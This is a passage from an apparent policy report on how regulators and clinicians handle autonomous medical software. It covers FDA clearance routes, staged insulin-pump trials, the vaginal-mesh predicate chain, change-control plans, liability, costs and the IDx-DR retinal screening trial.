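| Premarket approval | A supplement to the approval | Valid scientific evidence for the new use, normally from a clinical study | No reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective in the new patients |
| De Novo | Usually a 510(k), with its own device as the predicate | Equivalence, plus whatever the special controls demand | Unmet special controls, or a new intended use |
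| 510(k) | A new 510(k) | Equivalence to a predicate, often without a clinical trial | A new intended use, or a device less safe or effective than the predicate |

For a 510(k), US law tells the FDA to request only the information it needs to decide whether the two devices are equivalent.

More than 90% of AI devices take the 510(k) route, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. They used a language model to read the FDA's public summaries for 1,227 AI devices. Only about 10% of the summaries described a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases, and that share has barely changed over the years. The share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The summaries can leave things out, so the true shares for both kinds of testing may be higher.

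### Insulin pumps, from teenagers to toddlers

Automated insulin pumps spread from one group of patients to several others, with a new trial for each. The pump's software changes the dose by itself between meals, although users still have to enter what they eat. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness or die, and too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

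Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first such system in the United States. The FDA gave it premarket approval in 2016 for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. Tandem's Control-IQ software followed in December 2019 for the same age group. The FDA put the software in Class II through the De Novo route, and so had to write special controls for all later products of the same type.

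Those controls appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). A maker must supply clinical data covering every indication it wants. The label must rule out use in children except where data or other available information show that such use is safe. The software must record its dose commands, malfunctions and alarms. The FDA can also require the maker to collect data after launch to look for rare harms.

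A competitor that names Control-IQ as its predicate does not automatically gain permission to treat the same patients. The maker of one later controller did so and still ran a clinical study, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics.

Tandem's software went through a randomised trial in each new group of patients. Brown and colleagues (2019) tested it in teenagers and adults, Breton and colleagues (2020) in schoolchildren, Wadwa and colleagues (2023) in children aged two to five, and Kudva and colleagues (2025) in adults with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Insulet also tested Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump that sticks to the skin, group by group, but its trials compared patients only with their own earlier results. Brown, Forlenza and colleagues (2021) and Sherr and colleagues (2022) ran the two trials in type 1 diabetes.

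The last column of the table shows how much of the day patients spent with their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

| System and new group | US authorisation | People in the trial | Time in target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ, type 1, aged 14 and over | December 2019 | 168 | 71%, against 59% in the comparison group |
| Control-IQ, type 1, aged 6 to 13 | June 2020 | 101 | 67%, against 55% |
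| Control-IQ, type 1, aged 2 to 5 | By February 2025, as Control-IQ+ | 102 | 69%, against 56% |
| Control-IQ, type 2, adults | February 2025, as Control-IQ+ | 319 | 64%, against 52% |
| Omnipod 5, type 1, aged 6 and over | January 2022 | 240 | Children 68%, up from 53%; adults 74%, up from 65% |
| Omnipod 5, type 1, aged 2 to 5 | August 2022 | 80 | 68%, up from 57% |
| Omnipod 5, type 2, adults | August 2024 | 289 | Up by 20 percentage points |

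Small children were a demanding test of the software because they need tiny doses, eat unpredictably and often can't tell anyone that they feel unwell. They benefited about as much as adults did, but the adult trial could not have shown this.

Extending use to type 2 diabetes did not clearly bring in higher-risk patients, because dangerously low glucose is generally less common in type 2 than in type 1. The companies had started with type 1 because everyone who has it depends on insulin, much as heart valves went first to patients who could not have surgery. That choice was based on need, whereas starting with teenagers and adults limited the risk.

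Omnipod's evidence in type 2 diabetes was the weaker of the two. In its trial, SECURE-T2D, average HbA1c (a blood measure of glucose over roughly three months) fell by 0.8 percentage points (AJMC, 2024). It fell by 2.1 points in people who started at 9% or higher. But people who join a study when their glucose is unusually high tend to improve anyway. In the Control-IQ trial in type 2 diabetes, HbA1c fell by 0.9 points with the pump and by 0.3 points without it. If the same thing happened in SECURE-T2D, about a third of the improvement would have occurred without the pump.

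The FDA cleared the wider use after 13 weeks of data, noting that the 289 participants had no serious adverse events related to the technology. That is too few people to rule out a serious event that affects 1 user in 100. The decision still seems reasonable, because the improvement was large and the same software already had years of use in type 1 diabetes.

### Why widening worked for pumps

The companies' biggest advantage was that they could frequently measure the result they cared about. A glucose sensor that takes a reading every five minutes produces about 26,000 readings per person in 13 weeks. A trial of 100 children was therefore enough to show a clear difference in glucose control, although not in rare emergencies. Researchers could also use the same measure for a toddler and a 60-year-old. A prescription-renewal system has no comparable measure, because most of its mistakes would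 show up weeks later, if at all.

People with type 1 diabetes and their parents wanted the automated pump because they would otherwise have to adjust insulin themselves day and night. Some had built their own automated systems before companies sold them. Unlike Sedasys, which took over work that anaesthesiologists were paid to do, the pump took over work that patients were glad to give up.

The companies also had a strong commercial reason to run the next trial. American insurers already paid for insulin pumps and sensors, and each new patient group brought more customers. The FDA estimated that the first type 2 clearance could help expand access to millions of adults. By contrast, Ethicon's unfinished studies of Sedasys could only have removed a staffing requirement.

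Few products have these advantages, but a regulator can apply the same special controls to those that don't. A rule for AI prescribing could require every applicant to provide clinical data for each new group of patients and to store a record of every decision.

### How small steps led to vaginal mesh

Manufacturers can also use the 510(k) route to widen a product's use with very little evidence. Surgical mesh, a netting that supports weak tissue, is a well-documented example.

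Surgeons first used mesh to repair hernias. In the 1970s, gynaecologists began cutting hernia mesh to shape for pelvic organ prolapse, in which the womb, bladder or bowel drops and bulges into the vagina. This was off-label use, and manufacturers responded with products designed for it. The FDA used its 510(k) route to clear the first mesh for urinary incontinence in 1996 and the first for repairing prolapse through the vagina in 2002.

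Heneghan and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, found that 61 such devices all ultimately relied on equivalence to two products, a mesh from 1985 and the ProteGen sling, an incontinence device from 1996. ProteGen's maker recalled it in 1999 because of complications, but the devices whose clearance traced back to it stayed on the market. The researchers found no clinical trial evidence for any of the 61 at the time of clearance. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years later.

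In 2011, the FDA warned that serious complications of vaginal prolapse repair with mesh were not rare. The mesh could wear through the vaginal wall, cause pain and infection, and lead to repeated operations. In 2016, the agency moved these products to Class III, which required their makers to seek premarket approval. In 2019, it ordered the remaining makers to stop selling mesh for this use because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough compared with surgery without mesh.

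Mesh had a long record in hernia repair, and each new product resembled one already on sale. But mesh placed in the vagina to repair prolapse can fail in different ways. The FDA had the power to treat prolapse repair as a new intended use, as it did with the clotting test for stroke. It should have done so, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

Performance can also decline over a chain of predicates, even if the patients stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cancer-detection program finds 95% of tumours, and that the FDA accepts a successor as equivalent if it finds at most two percentage points fewer. The first successor finds 93% and becomes the predicate for the next program. If each later program also loses two points, the fifth successor finds 85%. It misses 15 tumours in 100 where the original missed five, even though the FDA accepted each program as equivalent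 to the one before it. Comparing each new program with the original as well as with its immediate predicate would prevent this.

### Predicates of AI devices

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. The software's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan can descend from one that only measured what a radiologist had already found.

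The researchers considered this a safety concern, but they found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. Chains of AI devices have therefore caused far less known harm than mesh did. A clinician still reads the output of most of these devices and may catch errors that the FDA's comparison missed. A chain that ended in autonomous software would lose that protection.

A predicate's recall history also matters. Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices cleared on the basis of a predicate with a Class I recall, the most serious kind, were about six times as likely to have such a recall. Some types of device are more dangerous than others, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, a reviewer who knows about the recall can ask whether the new device has the same fault.

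### The case against retesting every change

Most changes to a device are small and harmless. A maker might replace a battery, support a new camera or correct a spelling mistake on a screen. Some changes make the device safer, and requiring a clinical trial for each change would leave patients with the older, less safe version for longer. It might also discourage makers from fixing minor faults.

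Even without a trial, review takes time. The median AI device cleared in 2025 waited 142 days, according to Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review*. Review of Insulet's latest version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm took nearly six months, from 10 June to 3 December, according to the FDA's clearance letter (2025). The agency clears about 3,000 devices of all kinds through the 510(k) route each year. Sandalow and colleagues report that its staff shrank by nearly 15% between 2023 and September 2025.

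This is a good argument against retesting a product after every change, but it doesn't justify giving the product to new groups of patients without testing it on them. Control-IQ and vaginal mesh both spread through 510(k) clearances. Tandem tested Control-IQ in each new group first, while the mesh makers tested their products only after they were in use. A regulator can be lenient about changes such as a new battery and still be strict about adding new patients. For autonomous software, it should treat a reduction in human review as strictly as a new patient group.

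### Changes the FDA agrees to in advance

AI software creates a particular problem for this system because its makers want to retrain it often. Since 2022, US law has allowed a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its first application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry them out without applying again.

Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan lists the specific changes, describes how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker has to set the passing result in advance. If the new version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker must not release that version.

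The guidance allows three broad kinds of change: improvements in measured performance, new sources of input such as another camera, and some changes in how the device is used. The last kind can include improving the software for a particular subgroup, but only if the original indication covers that subgroup.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier edition of the guidance, gives hypothetical examples. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary from the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes the same limits in the current edition.

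| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for intensive care patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Program that analyses skin marks for doctors | Running on more smartphones | A version that patients use themselves |
| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for a subgroup already covered | The same change, tested by a different method from the one in the plan |
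| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection | Use in a patient population outside the original one |

A plan therefore can't normally add new groups of patients. The FDA says it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective after most changes to its indication. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the product.

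None of the examples removes a clinician's review, but the skin program comes close. The FDA objected to a version for patients because it would bring many new risks that the plan had not addressed. The FDA would surely object for the same reason if the ventilator program changed the settings itself, instead of a clinician entering them as now.

The maker of software such as ChestLink, which clears normal X-rays by itself, can enlarge the low-risk group just by loosening the threshold. Because the indication would stay the same, the maker could call this a performance adjustment. The FDA's examples do not cover this case, which may leave a gap. A sensible rule would treat any increase in the share of cases that no human sees as a wider use and require a new application.

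The guidance contains two useful protections against gradual decline. A maker should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the latest one, which addresses the problem of the cancer-detection program that got slightly worse at every step. A competitor that names the device as its predicate must use the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version separately.

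One company has described an update it made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company also had to check that the new version did no worse in subgroups of patients, and to test it on people whose data was not used to train it.

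Few makers use these plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices but could not identify what was keeping makers from using the plans. Use may be growing, since Innolitics counted plans for 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%.

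Outsiders can't easily check the plans. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) reviewed the public summaries for 34 radiology devices with plans. None described continuous performance monitoring or a fixed drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital using the software would have no way of knowing.

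European makers have less freedom to update their software. An update can count as a significant change and require a new assessment, so many makers freeze their software once it is on sale. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a reform would introduce plans like the American ones, but these would cover only changes the maker could foresee when it applied.

### A checklist for judging an extension

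The invented program from the start of this report adjusts blood-pressure tablets for adults aged 40 to 60 with healthy kidneys. Its maker now wants to include people up to 75. A regulator could ask five questions.

1. **Did someone fix the release criterion before the results came in?** It should name a harmful event, such as a dose change that could have put the patient in hospital, and the highest acceptable rate. It should also fix the number of patients, the version of the software and the method of counting.

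2. **Does the evidence come from the new group?** A good record in 50-year-olds justifies testing the program on 70-year-olds, with a doctor approving each dose, but not skipping the test. The regulator should also look at who took part. If nine in ten of the new patients were between 61 and 65, the study provides little evidence about people of 75, and the extension should stop at 65.

3. **Did independent reviewers examine individual cases?** They should not work for the maker, and they should reach their own decision before they see the program's. Their sample has to include doses that everyone accepted at the time, and someone has to find out what happened to the patients afterwards.

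4. **How far is the new use from the last one that anyone tested properly?** The maker should list every extension since the first approval, with the study behind each. Moving the limit from 70 to 75 looks minor by itself. It looks different if the move to 70 rested on a small study and the only large trial stopped at 60. The same list should show every reduction in human review, and every addition such as the diabetes medicines that Doctronic hopes to renew in Utah.

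5. **Can the regulator narrow the approval again, and quickly?** The FDA took eight years to get from its 2011 warning about vaginal mesh to its order to stop sales, and it could not remove the mesh from women who already had it. Software is easier to reverse. The maker could agree in advance to restore the old age limit within a day if harmful doses passed a set rate, much as Nolla's acne pilot must return to full physician review after a severe adverse event. But the patients over 60 would still need someone to manage their tablets the next morning, so the extension should depend on having enough doctors available to take them back.

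## Why clinicians resist and what changes their minds

Clinicians have a large say in whether anyone uses a machine that a regulator has approved. They object to autonomous systems on four main grounds: the machine may be unsafe, they may have to answer for its mistakes, they may lose income or standing, and it may disrupt their work.

Clinicians can raise the same objection for different reasons. A radiologist who says that software can't replace human judgement may be worried about a missed tumour, a lawsuit or her job. The best way to find out is to see what makes her drop the objection.

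| Ground | What should weaken it | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Trials showing that patients come to no more harm | A promise that the maker will pay damages |
| Liability | Insurance, or a contract that moves the risk to the maker | A higher fee for the clinician |
| Income or role | Pay that doesn't depend on doing the task | Better trial results |
| Disruption | Fewer alarms, better training, a few months of practice | Legal protection |

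Clinicians' reasons for resisting are hard to separate, since a safer machine also causes fewer lawsuits, but comparing countries helps. Most British hospital radiologists are salaried, and Nash and colleagues put the country's shortage of them at 30%, so few would lose money if software took over the normal X-rays. Their professional body is still cautious about autonomy, so fear of lost income can't be the whole explanation, though salaried doctors may worry about status.

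### What radiologists' organisations have said

In 2020, after an FDA workshop on AI in imaging, the chairs of the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the agency asking it not to create a route to market for autonomous software yet (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). They argued that scanners and patients differ between hospitals and that nobody had a reliable way to check that an algorithm kept working over time. They wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use and had a documented safety record.

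They objected even to software that only identifies normal scans, so restricting it to apparently easy cases did not win them over. But they welcomed one kind of autonomous software, which would look for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, in people scanned for another reason and send the result to the patient's care team.

This exception has two possible explanations. One is that a false alarm about osteoporosis does less damage than a missed cancer, and a radiologist would still read the scan. The other is that the software would add to radiologists' work without replacing any of it. The letter alone doesn't show which mattered more.

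American radiologists have since built much of the checking system they said was missing. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a national registry, Assess-AI, that compares software's results with radiologists' reports and with results from other hospitals. Its comments to the FDA (ACR, 2025) describe how some hospitals introduce a program over three to six months. They test it on old cases with known answers, then on a limited number of current patients, and only then release it to everyone. In 2026, the College's council approved guidance on using AI in imaging. In December, the College launched an accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI, which will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

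The registry's main standard of comparison is a radiologist's report, which an autonomous program removes. The registry would need a different check, such as having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software cleared.

RSNA remains wary of lighter regulation even for software that only advises. In February 2026, it opposed a petition to exempt some radiology programs from FDA review before sale (RSNA, 2026). It warned that such software may fail silently, because a missed finding looks like a normal result. It also wanted hospitals to be able to report problems to the FDA themselves, without relying on the maker.

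European and Australasian organisations have taken similar positions. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) describes autonomous AI as not currently permissible in Britain and not well supported by evidence, but accepts that it could play a greater role in time. The College wants evidence requirements to rise with the software's autonomy and potential harm. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists' *Autonomous AI Position Paper* (2024) calls for a human in the loop.

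In 2024, the European Society of Radiology and American, Canadian and Australasian societies issued a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues). It includes ways to judge whether a tool is suitable for "possible autonomous function", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. Oakden-Rayner, who objected to the idea of a low-risk "normal detector", co-wrote the statement. The societies thus left room for autonomy under conditions, a softer position than the Americans took in 2020.

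### The American Medical Association

In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous AI. The laws would require such tools to work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and to have auditable data on safety and efficacy, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The delegates also ordered a study of how states might license autonomous systems.

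Whether a device qualifies depends largely on what "direction" means. A doctor who prescribes an automated insulin pump directs its use without approving each dose, so the pump could qualify. Doctronic would be less likely to qualify, since patients sign up for it themselves.

Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that AMA delegates gave a mixture of reasons for resisting AI. One described an AI program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin of 11.2 for an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. Another, Leanna Knight, spoke of the sacrifices doctors make to be at the bedside, an argument about their role. She also warned that poor communities might get algorithms while others got doctors.

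The American Academy of Family Physicians preferred more study to an immediate resolution. Its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, said that renewing prescriptions for high blood pressure, depression or blood clots was more than an administrative task. She also mentioned controlled substances, which Doctronic is not allowed to renew.

The AMA followed in August with proposals for FDA oversight of generative AI, calling for risk-based rules that would protect patients and still support responsible innovation. In October, healthcare provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The groups argued that developers were best placed to evaluate the devices.

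### What surveys ask

Support for AI depends heavily on whether the question mentions supervision.

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Royal College of Radiologists, snap survey | Support for AI in their specialty | 78% in favour |
| British public, polled for the College | Support for AI in radiology in some capacity, with enough clinical oversight | 80% in favour |
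| Respondents to an informal RSNA poll, 2025 | Whether AI is ready to interpret chest X-rays autonomously | 68.4% no, 31.6% yes |
| 11,004 American adults, Pew Research Center, December 2022 | Comfort with a provider relying on AI for diagnosis and treatment advice | 60% uncomfortable |

The RSNA figures come from a voluntary reader poll in *AI and Chest X-Rays*, which doesn't give the number of respondents. The question was about interpreting every chest X-ray, so some who voted no might accept software that clears only normal ones, as Gefter, who argued their side, was inclined to do. The Pew survey is larger and more representative, but it dates from just after ChatGPT's launch.

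A British consultation suggests a lack of trust in regulators as well as in machines. Of 761 responses, 73% disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer consultations tend to have strong views, so this figure does not measure general opinion.

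None of these surveys separates the four grounds for resistance. A better survey would describe the same program to every clinician and vary one detail at random, such as who pays for its mistakes. If support rose sharply when the maker paid, liability would be the obstacle.

### Who is liable when the machine is wrong

A patient suing a doctor for malpractice must normally show that the doctor fell short of what a reasonably competent colleague would have done, and that this caused harm. AI advice already complicates this test. In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues ask whether a surgeon is negligent for following a flawed recommendation, or for ignoring one that was better than the surgeon's own plan.

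With an autonomous system, the doctor may have made no decision about the patient. Makers' instructions for radiology software typically hold the clinician responsible for every resulting decision, but Nash and colleagues note that this is hard to apply when no clinician sees the image. Bjarnason notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient has to sue a person or an organisation rather than the software.

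General legal principles suggest the following, though courts have yet to settle most of it.

| What went wrong | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The software erred on an eligible patient, and staff followed the instructions | The maker |
| Staff ignored a warning or used the wrong equipment | The clinic or hospital |
| A doctor knowingly enrolled a patient outside the indication | The doctor and the employer |
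| The software accepted a patient it should have refused | The maker |
| The patient gave a false answer | Unclear; it may depend on whether the maker should have checked |

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding device review, blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or label was unsafe. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements. The court had earlier allowed similar claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. Premarket approval can therefore leave the clinicians who use a device more exposed to lawsuits. A patient harmed by Sedasys, which had this approval, might have found it easier to sue the gastroenterologist than the maker, Ethicon.

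The *Riegel* case also involved off-label use. A doctor put a balloon catheter into a heavily calcified artery, which the label warned against, and inflated it past the stated limit until it burst. The court based its decision on the FDA's approval, not the doctor's conduct, but a maker would surely raise such facts in any case about off-label use.

A new EU directive on product liability makes it easier to bring claims against the makers of software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so a maker can't escape liability for a foreseeable use simply because it was off-label.

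Britain has been slower to settle who is liable. Members of the government's National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to adoption. The Royal College of Radiologists lists proposed solutions, including joint liability for the maker and the hospital, and sole liability for the maker when a system acts autonomously. In September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, published guidance on how its cover applies to AI. That cover already protects NHS hospital doctors from paying most damages themselves, but not from an investigation by their professional regulator.

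### Makers that accept the risk

Some makers have offered to take the liability. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020), in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, argued that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for its diagnostic errors when clinics use it properly and within its label. Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company behind IDx-DR, and the company has carried malpractice insurance for the product. The AMA has also said since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. Utah now requires companies in its programme to carry insurance or set money aside.

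No reported court decision appears to have tested a maker's promise to accept liability. A clinic would want to know whether the maker's insurance covers legal costs, what its limit is, and whether cover continues if the company fails. The promise applies only when the device is used within its indication, which gives clinicians a good reason to stay within it.

Insurance is hard to price for a new product. If 1,000 patients have used a system without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. At $300,000 per claim, the expected cost could be up to $900 per use. After 100,000 uses without a claim, that upper limit would fall to $9. Starting with low-risk patients can help a maker build the record that an insurer needs, but only for those patients.

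### What happens when software takes the easy cases

Restricting a machine to low-risk cases makes it less dangerous, but it leaves clinicians with all the difficult ones. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who no longer see normal X-rays could become more tired and make more mistakes.

An invented example shows how this could affect workload and pay. A department reads 100 X-rays, of which 60 are normal and take one minute each and 40 are abnormal and take three, for a total of 180 minutes. Software then clears 20 of the normal ones, about the same share of the total as in the NHS trial. This removes 20% of the X-rays but only 11% of the work. If the hospital cuts its radiologists' hours by 20%, those who remain have to work 11% faster. If it pays a flat fee for each X-ray, its radiologists earn 10% less per hour.

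Little direct evidence exists on how AI affects workload, and most of it concerns software that advises clinicians. In the Royal College's 2024 census, 56% of British radiology departments said AI had made no difference to their workload, and 37% said it had increased it. Introducing and monitoring the software takes time, as does checking its output. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist, told RSNA that correcting an AI-written report can be as burdensome as writing one. In a trial she cited, AI drafts cut the average time per X-ray only from about 189 seconds to 160. Autonomous reporting would remove the checking, so it could save more time than advisory software does.

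The worry about accuracy may be partly misplaced, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Removing normal images could therefore help radiologists find disease, although it might also lead to more false alarms.

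There is better evidence that clinicians can lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopy. When doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres had AI. Other changes over the period could explain some of the fall. Even so, hospitals need doctors who can still do the work themselves, because they may have to take patients back from an autonomous system.

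Trainees have the most to lose, because they learn what normal looks like from thousands of ordinary X-rays. Nash and colleagues suggest giving them teaching lists of normal images or having them read some of the X-rays that the software cleared. The second idea could also serve as a safety check, but a weak one, since a 10% sample of the X-rays cleared in the NHS trial would have contained only about three of the 31 significant misses.

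Restricting autonomous AI to low-risk cases seems to soften clinicians' resistance only a little. Anaesthesiologists' leaders dropped their outright opposition to Sedasys, but Utah's medical board objected to a programme that only renewed existing prescriptions. Clinicians who expect the restriction to be temporary have reason to judge the machine by what it may later be allowed to do.

### What has changed minds

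**Clinicians have accepted new arrangements more readily when they had control over them.** In Queensland, each nurse needed approval from the head of anaesthetics before giving propofol without close supervision. Relations with Utah's medical board improved after officials began consulting it before approving new pilots. The ACR recommends that hospitals find a *clinical champion*, a respected colleague who tests the software on local cases and teaches others. But a profession with control can set a standard that no competitor will ever meet. Agreeing on the release criterion before the results come in reduces that risk.

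Clinicians also resist less when software relieves a real shortage. In 2021, the World Health Organization recommended allowing software to replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. Many of the countries concerned have few radiologists for the software to displace. But a shortage isn't always enough. Britain has long queues for X-ray reports and still requires a human to sign each one.

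Clinicians are also more likely to trust trials that their own colleagues run. Radiologists led the MASAI trial of mammography software. The trial answered the safety objection without removing anyone's role, so it can't show whether safety or keeping their role mattered more to doctors.

Using a device is sometimes enough to change clinicians' minds. Nurses at Virginia Mason were anxious about Sedasys until they had used it. They mainly feared an unfamiliar way of working, and a trial report would probably have reassured them less than using the device did.

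### When the resisters were right

Evidence has supported the warning that software can fail in a new hospital. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the program. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and its overall accuracy was well below what its maker had reported.

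Radiologists had also seen earlier software disappoint. The FDA approved the first program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and most American clinics eventually adopted such tools. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no measurable benefit when they compared mammograms from 323,973 women read with and without the software. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

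Opponents have also been wrong. In 2020, the ACR and RSNA chairs thought safe autonomous reporting was "a long way off", but ChestLink, an autonomous reporting program, received its European certificate within two years. Later studies found that some programs missed few serious abnormalities. Nurses in Cairns have given propofol thousands of times with few complications, despite the claim that only anaesthesia specialists could give it safely.

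A doctor with an income to protect can still be right that a patient needs a blood test, so a regulator has to check each warning, whatever the motives behind it. Utah's officials refused to suspend Doctronic, but they soon proposed laboratory checks for patients on some anti-clotting drugs.

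## Making a restricted product pay

Even if a hospital's doctors are willing to use a restricted machine, the hospital still has to be able to afford it. The restriction makes that harder because fewer patients qualify and any supervision the regulator requires costs money.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic does 5,000 procedures a year. A machine saves the clinic $150 per eligible patient, but the approval requires a specialist on standby, who costs $400,000 a year. If 60% of patients are eligible, the clinic saves $450,000 and ends up $50,000 ahead. If only 50% are eligible, it saves $375,000 and loses $25,000 overall.

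In general, a clinic gains *Nes* − *F* a year, where *N* is the number of procedures, *e* the eligible share, *s* the saving on each eligible patient and *F* the fixed cost. This clinic breaks even when about 53% of its patients are eligible. The size of the clinic matters just as much:

| Procedures a year | 50% eligible | 60% eligible | 80% eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −$212,500 | −$175,000 | −$100,000 |
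| 5,000 | −$25,000 | +$50,000 | +$200,000 |
| 10,000 | +$350,000 | +$500,000 | +$800,000 |

The smallest clinic would lose money even if every patient were eligible. For the middle one, raising eligibility from 60% to 80% would be worth $150,000 a year, but removing the standby requirement would be worth $400,000. A company may therefore gain more from ending supervision than from adding patients.

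The $150 saving is also less certain than it looks. A clinic that already employs a specialist for its ineligible patients may pay nothing extra for standby, but it still pays the specialist's salary. It saves money only if it can schedule fewer specialist hours or use the freed time for other paid work.

The maker has fixed costs too. If it spends $30 million on development and trials, it has to recover $30 per use over a million uses. Over 100,000 uses, it has to recover $300 per use, twice what the clinic saves.

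Supervision can cost more than a cheap service charges. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal in Utah. If a doctor who costs $120 an hour spends three minutes checking each renewal, the check costs $6. On those assumptions, the company loses money on every renewal until the state stops requiring a doctor to check each one.

### What the FDA allowed IDx-DR to do

IDx-DR, the retinal screening program now sold as LumineticsCore, started from a much better position. The FDA required no specialist on site, and the eligible group was large. About 10.5% of Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. An FDA official said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* that about half of people with diabetes do not get the yearly eye examination that doctors recommend.

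According to the FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, healthcare providers may use the program to automatically detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. The photographs must come from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The company applied in January 2018, and the FDA granted the request three months later.

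The main trial enrolled 900 people aged 22 or over, none with eye symptoms, at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done eye imaging before and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients with a different camera, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the program's results. The investigators recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes so that enough participants would have the eye disease.

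The program and the experts both produced a usable result for 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy.

| | Observed | Adjusted for the extra high-risk patients | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 90.7% | 82.5% |

The published paper, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reports the adjusted figures, which is why two sets of figures circulate. Both sets exceed the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed sensitivity is 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true value could be a few percentage points below the target.

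The program cleared 581 patients, of whom 25, or about 1 in 23, had the disease. That rate is higher than the X-ray software's, but the missed cases were mostly mild. The program detected every patient with the more serious grades of retinopathy, but it missed 3 of the 19 whose detailed scans showed swelling in the central retina, which can threaten sight. The FDA accepted the risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings may catch what an earlier one missed.

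### How Medicare came to pay for the exam

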